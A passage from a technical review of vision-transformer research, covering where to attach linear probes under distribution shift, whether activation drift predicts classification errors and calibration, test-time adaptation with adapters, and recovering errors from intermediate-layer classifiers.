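| LN1 | normalizes the incoming token | 768 | 91.9% | 59.8% |
| MHA | attention mixes information between tokens | 768 | 92.0% | 61.9% |
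| RC1 | adds the result to the residual stream | 768 | 92.2% | 60.3% |
| LN2 | normalizes the new sum | 768 | 92.2% | 60.0% |
| FC1 | a linear map expands it | 3,072 | 92.3% | 59.9% |
| Act | a nonlinear function acts on each number | 3,072 | 85.3% | 63.4% |
| FC2 | a linear map compresses it again | 768 | 90.0% | 58.0% |
| RC2 | adds the result to the residual stream | 768 | 92.1% | 59.8% |

The accuracies come from the March study, with retrained probes and the best layer for each location. RC2 is the output of the block, where researchers normally attach a probe.

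The expanded activation, Act, came first on seven of the eleven datasets: all five corruptions, and the sketches and clipart from DomainNet. It led RC2 by 3.6 points on speckle noise and 3.4 on motion blur. But it was almost 7 points behind on clean CIFAR-10, and it also did poorly on flowers and pets. FC2, which comes directly after Act, was the worst location on most datasets.

### Fifteen models and eighteen datasets

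Odonnat and colleagues followed this in November 2026 with a much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. It covers 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters: supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, a successor to AIM that learns to generate both image patches and text. The 18 datasets range from pets and flowers to camera-trap photographs, simple line drawings and microscope images of cells. The researchers ran almost 90,000 evaluations, probing all eight locations in every block, and this time averaged the patch tokens instead of using the CLS token.

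Their baseline was a probe on RC2 in the last block. For each model and dataset, they computed the gain from moving the probe to the best location:

gain = (highest accuracy at any layer and location) − (accuracy at RC2 in the last layer)

When probes were retrained on each dataset, gains reached about 10 points. Gains were larger on harder datasets, as measured by the baseline probe's average error across all models (rank correlation 0.87).

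Some of that correlation comes from the definitions. On a dataset where the baseline already reaches 99.6%, no location can gain more than 0.4 points. Dividing each gain by the baseline's error removes this limit. For the ViT with 307 million parameters, the gains are then larger on the easier datasets. The best location removed about half of the baseline's errors on flowers and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but only 7% on Quickdraw, the line drawings. In the DINOv3 model of the same size, it removed none of the errors on flowers and 18% on Quickdraw. A better location does classify more additional images correctly on harder datasets, but these figures don't show that the last layer always loses a larger share of the available information on them.

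In a second experiment, the researchers varied the shift directly. They fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 and applied them unchanged to five corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. As severity increased, the gain from the best location grew and that location moved to earlier layers. This is good evidence that readouts from earlier layers withstand corruption better. Because the probes were fixed, the experiment can't establish whether the late layers had lost the class information or only encoded it differently.

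The retrained probes help answer that question for three of the corruptions at severity 5. Gains in this table are again in percentage points over RC2 in the last layer.

| Model | Parameters | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 2.0 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| ViT-L | 307 million | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 307 million | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| DINOv3-L | 307 million | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

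The smallest of these ViTs had clearly lost readable information by its last layer, at least in the average of its patch tokens, while DINOv3-L had lost almost none. Strong corruption therefore causes late layers to discard the class of a noisy image in some models but not others.

The families ranked in the same order over all 18 datasets. The best location reduced the baseline's error by 15.7% in supervised ViTs, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. The reduction was smaller in families with more pretraining, which ranged from about 0.25 trillion image tokens for the ViTs to 3.9 trillion for DINOv3, possibly because a model that has seen more images is more likely to have seen some like the new ones. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* presents the link with pretraining only as a correlation, since the families also differ in design, objective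 and data quality. Model size within a family had no significant effect.

The ranking is also evidence against autoregressive training as the main explanation. AIMv2, the only family with an autoregressive objective, gained less from a change of location than the supervised ViTs did. However, Skean and colleagues tested AIM, not AIMv2, so their result for AIM may still hold.

The best location for the probe was most often in the last layer. Moving to an earlier layer was often unnecessary once the probe could use a different part of the last block. Changing only the part generally helped more than changing only the layer, and changing both helped even more.

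### Why the expanded activation often works best

Act was the best location in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, followed by LN2 at 9.3%. RC2, the usual choice, was best in only 5.9%.

The researchers conclude that width alone doesn't explain Act's advantage over RC2, although Act typically has several times as many numbers per token. They compared Act with FC1, which is just as wide. In the last layer of the ViT with 307 million parameters, average accuracy was 68.2% for Act, 66.0% for RC2 and 64.3% for FC1. The order was the same in the other three families.

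The comparison is less informative, though, because FC1 is a linear map of LN2. In this ViT, FC1's 4,096 values are all weighted sums of the same 1,024 values, so a linear probe on FC1 can't separate any images that a linear probe on LN2 couldn't in principle separate. Act comes after the nonlinear function, so its values can vary in many more independent directions. A fairer test of width would reduce Act to the width of the residual stream before fitting the probe, much as Uselis and Oh reduced the layers of their ResNet to a common size.

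The toy example shows what the nonlinear function can add. If the class depends on whether an image's two numbers, a and b, have the same sign, no linear probe can classify all four images correctly. Suppose the network then computes two new numbers, a + b and −a − b, and sets negative results to zero. (Transformers mostly use smoother functions, but the effect is similar.) The activations (2, 1) and (−2, −1) become (3, 0) and (0, 3), while (2, −1) and (−2, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new numbers add up to 3 when the signs match and 1 when they don't, so a linear probe can now separate the classes.

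The function also changes what information remains after averaging over patches. If a feature is +1 in one patch and −1 in another, its average is 0, as though it were absent from both. Setting negative values to zero first makes the average 0.5, so the probe can detect that the feature occurred somewhere in the image. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because Act also did best on corrupted images in the March study, which used only the CLS token and so did not average over patches.

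Odonnat and colleagues suggest that expanding a token may separate features that overlap in the narrower residual stream, and that the nonlinear function may then filter out noise. They also cite the view that the feedforward network acts as a memory, in which the expanded numbers respond to patterns in the input and FC2 turns those patterns into an output. FC2 has to compress 3,072 numbers into 768, which could explain why probes trained on its output perform so badly. Neither study provides direct experimental support for these explanations.

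### When the expanded activation fails

The two studies seem to conflict on Act in the last layers. In the March study, the accuracy of probes on Act under shift was highest in the middle of the network and fell sharply towards the end. In November, the same researchers recommended probing Act in the last layer.

They had switched from using the CLS token to averaging the patch tokens, and they had added many more models. The results for individual models suggest which change mattered. The table shows average accuracy over the 18 datasets for probes retrained on the averaged patch tokens.

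| Model | Parameters | RC2, last layer | Act, last layer | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 61.8% | 55.2% | 65.2% |
| ViT-L | 307 million | 66.0% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 60.4% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 74.8% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| DINOv3-B | 86 million | 76.6% | 76.3% | 77.8% |

ViT-B, which has the same size and pretraining data as the model in the March study, still has a poor last-layer Act when the probe receives averaged patches instead of the CLS token. The larger ViTs don't have this problem, which is why the averages over all models look favorable. Small size alone doesn't explain it, because DINOv2-B is as small as ViT-B and its last-layer Act is better than RC2. Why ViT-B behaves this way remains unexplained.

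Pooling probably matters in other ways. On speckle noise, the best location in ViT-B reached 70.6% with averaged patches, compared with 63.4% for the CLS token in the March study. The two studies may have prepared the activations differently, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. A higher score for averaged patches makes sense, though, because the CLS token gathers most of its information in the second half of a ViT, so a probe on it in a middle block can miss class information that the patch tokens already contain.

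Averaging the patches may in turn understate how much usable information the last layer keeps. If a supervised ViT classifies from its CLS token, training does nothing to keep the last block's patch outputs useful. Some of the large gains in the supervised ViTs could therefore come from a weak last-layer baseline. This concern doesn't apply to AIMv2, which has no CLS token. Probing both the CLS token and the averaged patches at every layer of the same models would show how much of the difference between families is due to pooling.

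### Choosing a location without knowing the answers

All the figures for the best location depend on knowing the test results, which is why *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* calls them "oracle" gains. A model with 24 blocks has 192 possible locations, and the researchers picked the one with the highest test accuracy for each dataset, so some of the gain is luck. The tests with retrained probes on corrupted images used 2,000 images each, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Even if all locations were equally good, the highest of many such scores would usually lie above the baseline. Luck could explain many of the half-point gains, but the 10.5-point gain for ViT-B on speckle noise is far too large to be luck.

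Always probing Act in the last layer avoids this problem because the rule is fixed in advance. It beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 combinations and recovered 41.9% of the oracle gain on average. Searching all layers for the best RC2 recovered 31.9%, even though the search uses test accuracy and the rule does not. On DomainNet and two datasets collected under natural shifts, the rule improved the models with 307 million parameters in 89.3% of cases, by 1.8 points on average. However, the researchers chose the rule after seeing these results, so its success on new models and datasets could be lower.

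The rule also does badly in ViT-B, where it lowers average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2% and a user would have no warning. In March, Odonnat and colleagues had suggested probing LN2 as a safer choice for that kind of model when the amount of shift is unknown. In their tests, LN2 was rarely the most accurate, but its accuracy stayed much steadier in the last layers than Act's.

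## Whether the size of drift predicts errors

Measuring drift requires a clean copy of each image but no labels, whereas finding the best layer for a damaged image requires labeled test data. If drift predicted errors, one could estimate how much a corruption reduces a model's accuracy before labeling anything. There is good evidence that drift predicts errors across different corruptions in one model, but much weaker evidence that it does so for single images or across models.

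### Drift and error under 75 conditions

Sabour and colleagues tested the link on a ViT-B/16 whose weights they kept fixed. They used all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, with 10,000 images each, then repeated the test on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per condition. For each condition they computed the relative drift δₗ at every depth, from the input embedding to the last block, and took the average:

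D = (1/(L + 1)) Σ δₗ

They then compared D with the model's error rate on the same images. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line, was 0.73 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.78 on ImageNet-C. The rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.87. Because D averages over all depths, we can't tell from these figures whether early or late drift matters more.

### Why severity has to be held fixed

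Stronger corruption generally increases both drift and error, and that alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose noise and blur have these effects:

| Condition | Drift | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, severity 1 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Blur, severity 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.6 | 60% |

The correlation between drift and errors across the four conditions is 0.88. But at both severities, the corruption with more drift causes fewer errors.

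Sabour and colleagues therefore subtracted the average drift and error at each severity and correlated what was left. This correlation is −1 in the example, but in their data it was 0.63 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.53 on ImageNet-C. So at the same severity, corruptions that move the activations further tend to cause more errors. Drift accounts for about 40% (0.63²) of the remaining variance in error on CIFAR-100-C and 28% (0.53²) on ImageNet-C.

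The estimates are imprecise because the five severities of a corruption such as fog are not independent tests. To allow for this, the 95% intervals come from resampling whole corruptions, with all five severities kept together. The intervals are 0.39 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.19 to 0.77 on ImageNet-C. At the low end of the ImageNet-C interval, drift would account for only about 4% of the variance.

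Severity levels are also not comparable across corruptions, so some of the correlation that remains at a fixed level may arise because level 5, for example, is harsher for some corruptions than for others. In that case, drift would still be useful for ranking corruptions, but it would not necessarily cause the errors.

*HOLE* reports a similar pattern with a different measure. In layer 11 of a ViT, a score for how well each class stayed in one cluster fell from 0.87 on clean images to 0.37 under the strongest Gaussian noise, and the decline tracked the loss of accuracy. Computing the score requires class labels, and anyone who has those can compute accuracy directly, though the paper calls the score an indicator that does not require accuracy.

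### From conditions to single images

Average drift can correlate with error rate across conditions without showing which images the model misclassifies. Suppose one corruption has an average drift of 0.2 and an error rate of 20%, and another has an average drift of 0.6 and an error rate of 60%. If all images under the same corruption had the same drift, drift would predict both error rates but could not help find the misclassified images.

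In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between drift and errors more directly, using individual images. They applied one type of edit, such as JPEG compression, to each image at five strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all the versions. The radius is 0 if the embeddings coincide and can reach 1. For both CLIP and DINOv2, images with a larger radius had lower average accuracy, and the decline was roughly linear. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with a small average error.

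This comparison keeps the model and the type of edit fixed, so differences between corruptions can't explain the result, but differences between images could. For example, an ambiguous photograph may have an unstable embedding and also be hard to classify when clean. Repeating the test only on images the model classifies correctly when clean would show whether drift predicts new errors. An average trend can also hide a lot of scatter.

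Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, measured that scatter on 2,000 road scenes. CLIP compared each scene with written descriptions of hazards, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and of safe roads. The hazard score was

Λ(x) = (highest similarity to a hazard) − (highest similarity to a safe road)

and a positive score counted as a hazard. For each corruption, Richards correlated the drift of an image's embedding with the change in its score, and counted how often the verdict reversed.

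| Corruption | Rank correlation | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% |

Motion blur reversed the most verdicts, although drift correlated only moderately with the change in score. Under occlusion, which hides part of the scene, drift predicted the change in score poorly.

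The reason is partly geometric. Let f(x) be the image embedding, and let g_h and g_n be the embeddings of the best-matching hazard and safe description. If those two descriptions stay the same after the corruption, then

Λ(x′) − Λ(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] · (g_h − g_n)

Only drift along the direction g_h − g_n changes the score. The change is therefore at most the size of the drift times the length of g_h − g_n, which Richards estimated at 0.70 to 1.10. The largest changes in the data were about 0.05 to 0.07 times the size of the drift, so even for these, roughly a tenth of the drift or less lay along g_h − g_n.

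Whether a verdict reverses also depends on how close the score was to zero. If the score changes by at most 0.06 times the drift, a drift of 0.2 can change it by at most 0.012. This can reverse a verdict with a score of 0.01 but not one with a score of 0.05.

Richards compared each verdict with the one for the clean image, not with a human label, so a reversal is not necessarily an error. The direction of a reversal matters for safety, but the size of the drift can't distinguish a missed cyclist from a false alarm. Motion blur turned 20.1% of verdicts from hazard to safe and 4.2% from safe to hazard, while occlusion turned 2.5% from hazard to safe and 15.3% from safe to hazard.

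### Pulling corrupted trajectories back

If drift causes errors, reducing it should prevent some of them. Sabour and colleagues tried this with Drift-TTA, a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the unlabeled images it is given in use. They kept the network's weights fixed and added adapters, which are small trainable branches next to some of the linear maps in each block. Each adapter can change a map's output along at most four directions. The adapters start at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before.

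Training used pairs of clean and corrupted images and minimized

Σₗ ‖h̃ₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖² + ‖õ(x′) − o(x)‖² + penalties

where h̃ₗ and õ are the adapted network's activations and class scores, and hₗ and o are those of the original network. The first term pulls the corrupted image's trajectory towards the clean one, and the second does the same for the class scores. The penalties discourage large corrections and unnecessary changes to clean images. No class labels are needed.

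A second version of the method also works without clean images. It takes an already corrupted image, damages it further and trains the adapters to undo the extra damage. The trained adapters then apply the same correction to corrupted images without the extra damage. This can work only if the extra damage moves the activations in roughly the same direction as the original damage.

For either version, an optional step adjusts each adapter's strength for each batch of test images to lower the entropy of the class probabilities, which makes the predictions more confident.

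For each of the 15 corruptions, the researchers trained adapters on the other 14. The table gives average accuracy at severity 5. The CIFAR-100-C figures include the optional step.

| Test set | No correction | Trained with clean images | Trained without clean images | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-Tiny | 76.5% | 87.2% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
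| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 55.5% | 60.7% | 60.2% | 66.1% |

The correction produces large gains on the CIFAR sets, but several methods that do not align individual trajectories did better on ImageNet-C. Under impulse noise on CIFAR-100-C, the version of the correction trained without clean images lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%.

### Corruptions absent from training

Leaving out one corruption is a mild test, because adapters trained without Gaussian noise have still trained on shot noise and impulse noise. Sabour and colleagues therefore also trained a single set of adapters on all 15 corruptions and tested it on four others. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.4% with clean training images and the optional step. The table compares this method with PEA, which aligns the statistics of intermediate features with those of the original training data.

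| New corruption | No correction | Drift-TTA | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 64.3% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.9% | 56.9% | 50.4% |
| Spatter | 69.1% | 70.5% | 73.9% |
| Saturation | 73.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% |

Nearly all of Drift-TTA's gain comes from speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble corruptions in the training set. It improved accuracy by only about a point on spatter and saturation, where PEA gained more than four points, so larger gains were possible. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 80.3% under speckle noise but by less than two points under spatter and saturation. The adapters seem to have learned to correct particular kinds of corruption rather than corruption in general.

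Sabour and colleagues also derived a limit on how much mismatch can remain on new corruptions. Let R be the average squared mismatch between the adapted network's activations and scores and their targets. If the mismatches in training follow a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in all d dimensions, their result can be written as

R_test ≤ R_train × (1 + 2√(κ/d) + 2κ/d)

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of mismatches on the test images differs from the one in training. If κ/d is 0.01, the mismatch can be at most 22% larger than in training. But κ is unknown before the test, and the researchers point out that the result does not guarantee better accuracy.

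### Whether the trajectory is what matters

The experiment would be stronger evidence that drift causes errors if the loss contained only the trajectory term. The second term trains the class scores directly, so it could improve accuracy even if the earlier layers' activations didn't matter. Sabour and colleagues did not train versions with only one of the two terms. A version that aligned only the last layer would also help, because a correct last layer is enough for a correct prediction.

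PEA is the nearest substitute in their comparison because it aligns intermediate features without training the class scores to match. It raised accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100-C and from 55.5% to 64.5% on ImageNet-C, so correcting intermediate features can be enough for a large gain. But PEA aligns statistics across many images, so these results don't show whether each image has to return to its own clean trajectory.

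Experiments conflict on which layers to correct. *TAME* (2026), a defense of CLIP against adversarial changes, reached 61.7% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images when it aligned layers 0 to 4, 61.1% with all layers and 59.3% with only layers 10 to 12. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) instead got better results from later layers on corrupted images. With a ViT-Base on ImageNet classes, accuracy was 63.7% when it recalibrated activations in the upper half of the blocks, 36.3% in all blocks and 22.6% in the lower half. The methods and disturbances differ, so neither result settles which layers matter. But in both, correcting every layer was less accurate than correcting the best subset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that less drift everywhere means fewer errors.

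*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) instead varied the type of feature it aligned. Aligning whole-image features was effective on distorted images, and aligning local features and attention as well improved accuracy. The networks were then trained further on classification, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of drift either.

### Calibration

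A model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes less trustworthy. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top class. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

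ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident about 100 images and gets 60 right, its ECE is 30%. A model that is 60% confident and gets 90 right has the same ECE, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Sabour and colleagues computed ECE at severity 5. The adapters in this table were trained with clean images. The other method is PEA for the ViT and BITTA for CLIP.

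| Method | ViT, CIFAR-100-C | ViT, ImageNet-C | CLIP, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.1% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Adapters | 8.5% | 17.8% | 4.5% |
| Adapters and optional step | 8.1% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| Other method | 18.0% | 33.4% | 18.0% |

Drift-TTA is better calibrated than the other methods in all three columns, as the paper emphasizes. On ImageNet-C, however, the corrected ViT is worse calibrated than the uncorrected one, even though bringing its trajectories closer to clean ones made its predictions more accurate.

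Under fog, the uncorrected ViT must have been underconfident on many images. It was right 65.7% of the time and had an ECE of 48.1%, and overconfidence could account for at most 34.3 points of that because confidence cannot exceed 100%. With the adapters, the ViT may have been underconfident on average, since the optional step, which makes predictions more confident, lowered its ECE from 17.8% to 13.0%. The same step nearly tripled ECE in CLIP, perhaps because it made that model overconfident.

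*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also found that whether shift worsens or improves calibration depends on the model. Older classifiers were overconfident on familiar data and became more overconfident under shift. Newer ones tended to be underconfident on familiar data, and shift often brought them closer to calibration.

Making predictions more confident during adaptation is risky unless the model is underconfident. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that TENT, a method that lowers prediction entropy, tripled calibration error under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error on ImageNet-C tends to increase as adapted models become more accurate than the original.

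### Satellite models that move less and make more confident errors

Lehmann and colleagues found that models with less drift did not always fail less often. They studied 16 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into activations for a separate classifier. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters, which they left out of the drift analysis. They tested the classifiers, which were fixed linear probes, on satellite and aerial images from four datasets, with added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur.

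On clean images, the two groups were almost equally accurate (0.847 for the satellite encoders and 0.839 for the others) and similarly well calibrated (ECE of 0.034 and 0.038). Under corruption, the satellite encoders' final activations stayed more similar to the clean ones, with an average CKA of 0.82 compared with 0.61 for the others. But their calibration was worse in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Under moderate cloud, ECE was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the others. Nearly all the models were overconfident.

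Lehmann and colleagues also counted the images with above-median drift, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong prediction. These made up about 14% of the test images for the satellite encoders and 6% for the others. Because the cutoff is a median, half of the images count as high-drift even in an encoder whose activations barely change. The figures can therefore be used to compare how often the two groups of encoders make confident errors. They don't establish that high-drift images are riskier than low-drift ones, because the same count wasn't reported for the low-drift half.

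Confidence was also nearly unrelated to how far an image had drifted, with an average rank correlation of −0.07 for the satellite encoders and −0.17 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the probe's confidence should not be expected to fall if corruption hardly moves the activations. That can only be part of the explanation, because a prediction can't change from right to wrong unless the activations cross a class boundary. The satellite encoders' activations must therefore have moved in ways that change the probe's predictions but hardly affect CKA, probably along directions with low variance.

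One satellite encoder, Panopticon, does not fit the pattern. Its CKA was 0.79, close to its group's average, but only 3% of its test images were confident high-drift errors, the lowest share of any encoder. It was trained to handle images from any sensor, which may have helped, but this explanation is untested. High similarity between clean and corrupted activations is therefore not enough to make a model overconfident.

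Lehmann and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. In all 15 conditions, encoders with higher CKA tended to have a larger rise in ECE. But the median rank correlation was only 0.39, and the 15 results are not independent because they come from the same encoders. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. Training on everyday photographs often includes blur and color changes, while many satellite models train mostly with crops, flips and hidden patches. Isolating the effect of the training images would require encoders that match in all these respects.

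The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant fitted on clean images, left the satellite encoders' ECE under moderate cloud at 0.40. A Gaussian-process probe, which is designed to represent uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions stopped improving accuracy as corruption grew stronger, because many of the errors had high confidence scores.

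### Drift within one model and across models

The findings of Sabour and Lehmann and their colleagues can both be true, because they compare different things. Sabour and colleagues compared corruptions within one model, while Lehmann and colleagues compared models under the same corruptions. Two imaginary models show how the results can differ:

| Severity | Drift in model A | Error of model A | Drift in model B | Error of model B |
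|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.8 | 30% |

Within each model, drift predicts error perfectly. At every severity, though, the model with less drift makes more errors, and across all six conditions the correlation is −0.17. The satellite study contains a similar combination. In every encoder, CKA fell as corruption grew stronger, and average accuracy fell too. Yet the encoders with the highest CKA tended to lose the most calibration. (The outcomes differ as well, since the satellite encoders stood out for their overconfidence much more than for their error rate.)

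The geometry of a linear classifier explains why drift is not comparable between models. Suppose the correct class leads another class by a margin m, and w is the difference between their weight vectors. If the activation drifts by a distance d at an angle θ to the direction that favors the wrong class, the prediction changes when

d · ‖w‖ · cos θ > m

Within one model, the weights and clean margins stay the same, so a larger d often means more errors. Between models, the weights, margins and typical angles all differ, so a model with wide margins can drift more than one with narrow margins and still make fewer errors.

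*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen video encoders of similar size on 174 kinds of action. When large parts of each clip were hidden, VideoPrism's features kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the clean features, but its accuracy was only 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 reached 46.1% on the same clips. VideoPrism also had the highest similarity and the largest relative loss of accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that its training made its features stable but less able to distinguish similar actions.

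A cosine of 0.98 may also be weak evidence of stability, because even unrelated clips would have similar representations if all clips shared a large common component. It therefore helps to compare drift with the distance between unrelated inputs, as *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did for models that answer questions about images. Adding text to an image moved its representation by 0.177 on average, not much less than the average distance of 0.228 between unrelated images. Such shifts occurred even when the answer stayed the same. Dividing drift by the distance between unrelated inputs would make models easier to compare, but it still would not account for margins or the direction of the drift.

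The ranking of models by drift can also depend on the corruption. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DINOv2's embeddings spread less than those of a CLIP model of the same size under JPEG compression (0.038 compared with 0.084) but more under defocus blur (0.146 compared with 0.108). CLIP's ViTs had less spread than its ResNets of similar size under every type of edit, and the paper concludes that ViTs are generally more robust. This is a fair description of the embeddings, but showing that the ViTs also lose less accuracy would require measuring accuracy directly.

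## Spotting and correcting single errors from intermediate layers

Average drift can rank corruptions, but it can't show whether the classifier got a particular photograph wrong. Measuring drift requires a clean copy of the image, and a picture taken in fog has none. We can still track how the image's own activations change from layer to layer. If an early layer points to one class and the last layer to another, the disagreement might reveal an error, and the early layer might even be right.

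### Overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to each of several CNNs, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. In one version of the experiment, they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same. They used the term "overthinking" for cases where an internal classifier was already right before the last layer. The remaining layers usually just waste computation in these cases, but sometimes they change the right answer to a wrong one.

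A VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, classified 59% of test images correctly. For another 16%, the final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. Across all the networks and datasets, up to half of the errors were of this kind.

Using these early correct answers requires a rule for when to stop. Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold or, if none did, took the most confident answer. This raised the frozen VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, a gain of about 2 of the possible 16 points. The correct answers that later layers changed had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so most of them did not pass the threshold.

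The rule worked much better against a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. A backdoored VGG-16 labeled almost any CIFAR-10 image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such images, the fourth internal classifier was 87% accurate, while the final one was only 12% accurate. Stopping at a confidence of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%.

To flag errors without correcting them, Kaya and colleagues added up how far the final class probabilities were from each internal classifier's:

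confusion(x) = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|

Only 5.5% of the VGG-16's wrong predictions had less confusion than the average correct prediction, while 24% had more confidence. This suggests that confusion is the better warning sign, but the average may be a stricter cutoff for one score than for the other. A fairer test would choose cutoffs that produce the same number of false alarms for both scores.

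### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures how early a network reaches its final prediction for an input. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to the input's and took the most common class among them. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final prediction. For example, if the most common classes in a five-layer network are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and the final prediction is cat, the prediction depth is 4.

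In ResNets, VGGs and fully connected networks, predictions that settled in earlier layers (those with a smaller prediction depth) were more often right and more likely to agree with those of other networks trained on different subsets of the data. Such stable predictions can still be wrong. For example, the networks consistently mistook some images of birds in flight against a blue sky for airplanes from the early layers onward.

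For some images, the neighbors at an early layer gave the right class but those at later layers did not. On 100 such CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 was right 25% of the time, and the neighbors at layer 4 were right 98% of the time. Finding these images required their labels, however. Baldock and colleagues chose images whose predictions settled at a late layer when the network had not trained on them but at an early layer when it had. When the prediction for a training image settles early, its neighbors at early layers usually share its true class, so the selection favored images that layer 4 would get right.

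### How many errors some earlier layer gets right

Both of these studies used older kinds of network. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, repeated the question for DINOv2's ViT-B. They trained a separate probe with one hidden layer on the CLS token after each of the twelve blocks, for each of 16 datasets. Their recovery rate is the share of the last probe's errors that at least one earlier probe gets right:

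recovery rate = (a_any − a_last) / (100 − a_last)

Here a_last is the last probe's accuracy in percent, and a_any is the percentage of images that at least one of the twelve probes classifies correctly. The rate ranged from 18% on ImageNet to 76% on both handwritten digits and STL-10.

These figures overstate how many errors could be corrected in practice, because nobody knows in advance which probe is right. In a two-class task, for example, a rule that always reversed the last layer's answer would correct every error, for a recovery rate of 100%, but it would also misclassify every image that the last layer gets right.

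Probes that know nothing can do well too. If eleven earlier probes guess independently among K classes, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/K)¹¹

| Dataset | Classes | Measured recovery rate | Eleven random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM (tissue images) | 2 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 18% | 1% |

With ten classes, random guessing recovers 69% of errors in this sense, yet any one guesser would be right only 10% of the time. Unlike random guessers, the real probes tend to fail on the same images, which is why the rate on PCAM is so far below chance. But the 67% rate on CIFAR-10 is not in itself evidence that earlier layers hold information the last probe missed. The probe on the first block corrected 17 of the 132 errors there, or 13%, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet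 rate is better evidence, although it is the lowest in the table. Even on ImageNet, a few more probes trained on the last layer from different random starting points would also correct some errors, and they would make a better baseline than guessing.

Simple ways of combining the probes did worse than the best single layer, which confirms how hard the choice is. The best single layer had an average accuracy of 89.5% over the 16 datasets, compared with 88.4% for averaging the probes' probabilities and 65.3% for a majority vote. At least one probe was right on 93.7% of images.

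### Correction entropy

Di Salvo and colleagues also measured whether the corrections come from a few layers or from many. Let c_l be the probability that layer l is right when the last layer is wrong, and divide each by their sum to get shares s_l. Correction entropy is

H = −Σ s_l ln s_l

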